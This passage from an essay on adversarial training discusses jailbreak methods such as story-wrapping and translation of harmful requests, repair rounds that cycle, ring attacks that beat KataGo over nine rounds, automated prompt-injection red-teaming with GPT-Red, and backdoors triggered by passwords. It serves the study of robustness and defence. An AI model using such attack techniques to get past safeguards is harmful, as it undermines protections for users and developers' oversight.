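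The latent-trained Llama-3 model appears to fit this pattern, because PAIR, which uses no gradients, worked much better on it than GCG did. But best-of-N sampling also uses no gradients and never succeeded, so weakness against new wording is still the more likely explanation. A stronger gradient attack would help settle the question.

### Repairs that go round in circles

Rounds of attack and repair can also continue forever without progress. Suppose an attacker can either put a harmful request into a story or translate it, and the developers can train the model against one kind of prompt or both. The table gives the attack success rates.

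| Model trained against | Stories | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 10% | 60% |
| Translations | 60% | 10% |
| Both | 15% | 15% |

If the developers begin with the model trained against stories, the attacker switches to translations. The developers then choose the model trained against translations, because it limits that attack to a 10% success rate, compared with 15% for the model trained against both. The attacker returns to stories, and the developers return to their first model. Every round looks like progress because the attack's success rate falls from 60% to 10%. Developers who respond only to the latest attack never choose the model trained against both, which would limit the attacker to 15% with either attack.

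Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this can happen even with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of the input. In one of their experiments, many features average +0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, and the attacker can shift each feature by 0.02. If the classifier gives such a feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.01 and +0.01. A classifier trained on the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original data the other way, and the next classifier goes back to a positive weight.

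This game has a stable solution, a Nash equilibrium, in which the attacker shifts each of these features by exactly 0.01, so that both classes have the same average. The classifier then gives these features no weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this game produces the same robust classifier. However, alternating between the strongest attack and the best response to it may never reach an equilibrium.

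In the experiment, alternating training produced a classifier that was 100% accurate on clean data and 0% under attack. Putting the formula for the worst attack directly into the training objective gave 70% accuracy on both, about the most that the one robust feature in the data allows. This method can't be used on a neural network because no such formula exists for one.

The number of weight updates the classifier makes against each attack also matters. When Balcan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, alternating training with one update per attack made it about as robust as the direct method did. With two updates it lost about 10 percentage points of robust accuracy, and with three almost 20. If the result carries over to language models, rounds that reuse the same prompts for many updates are more likely to cycle than latent adversarial training, which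 renews its attack before every update. Keeping the attacks from earlier rounds should reduce that risk, as it would in the example with stories and translations.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Developers have long been making repeated repairs to programs that play the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a free program that can defeat top human players. KataGo misjudges whether a large group of its own stones is safe when the group forms a ring. One of the researchers learned to exploit this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

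KataGo's developer added positions with such rings to the program's training, and the new version never lost to the original attacker. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained that attacker further against the new version and raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%. This took 8% as much computation as training the new version had. Another attacker learned a trick that did not involve rings.

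They then ran nine rounds of their own. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate levelled off. The attacker then trained against the frozen defender until it won most games or used up its budget.

Each defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games. It could usually beat all the earlier attackers too if it had enough time to search for moves. The repairs therefore lasted, probably because the defender's training data included games from every previous round. But the attackers kept finding new versions of the ring. Human players see only slight differences between these versions and find them equally easy to counter.

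After nine rounds, the final attacker won 42% of its games even when the defender examined 65,536 positions before each move. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate defenders, using less than 5% of the computation spent on the defender. It won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the defender examined 4,096.

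The rounds also show how a stopping rule can fail. The defenders from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did well against the attackers trained to beat them, so a developer might have stopped after any of those rounds, but the final attacker could beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had become stuck on poor strategies and that these defenders were no more robust than the final one.

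A different kind of network did not solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a transformer, and a ring attack beat it in 78% of games. They suspect the weakness comes from training a program mainly against itself, which may lead it to explore few unusual positions.

A Go program should be easier to defend than a chat model. An attacker can make only a limited number of moves, the programs play far better than any human, and playing well does not conflict with resisting attacks. The failure to defend Go programs is therefore discouraging for language models, although it does not prove that they will fail in the same way.

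### Whether broader attacks are enough

Tseng and colleagues remain hopeful about adversarial training. Defending a Go program against any fixed attack took little computation, so they infer that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make it fully robust. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, and they suggest latent adversarial training as one way to find attacks faster.

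The best evidence for this view comes from GPT-Red, which trained against many defenders at once. In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders became more robust, and faster, when the attacker learned alongside them than when it stayed fixed. In a test based on a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The scenarios were not in the training data, but GPT-Red had also produced attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so a different attacker might do better. GPT-5.6 also withstood all the attacks that people had written for the competition, but those people had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6, which is the weakness that Nasr and colleagues found in fixed tests. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness is "far from solved" and that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red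 does not.

The opposing view is that training on a finite set of attacks can never be enough. Nasr and colleagues argue that real attacks will inevitably differ from those in training because attackers can always try something new. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' proof about compliant openings supports this view because it concerns a case that training never covered.

This is a correct argument against guarantees, but it does not show that broader training must fail in practice. All machine learning relies on finite data, and models often handle new cases well. People can learn to defend against ring attacks in Go from a short explanation, while the Go programs trained on a great many examples and still did not learn the general idea. The problem is therefore partly how little the programs learn from each attack. A larger collection of attacks may help, but at that rate it might have to be enormous.

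One way to compare the two views is to measure whether attacks take more effort as training continues. The Go results after nine rounds were mixed. When the final defender had a small search budget, the new attacker learned to beat it sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program. With a larger search budget, the defender was much harder to beat than the undefended program had been.

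Broader text attacks are least likely to help with backdoors, because even a huge set of prompts will almost certainly lack a long password. Latent attacks do not need the password, but Sheshadri and colleagues still had to know roughly what behaviour to aim for in their experiment.
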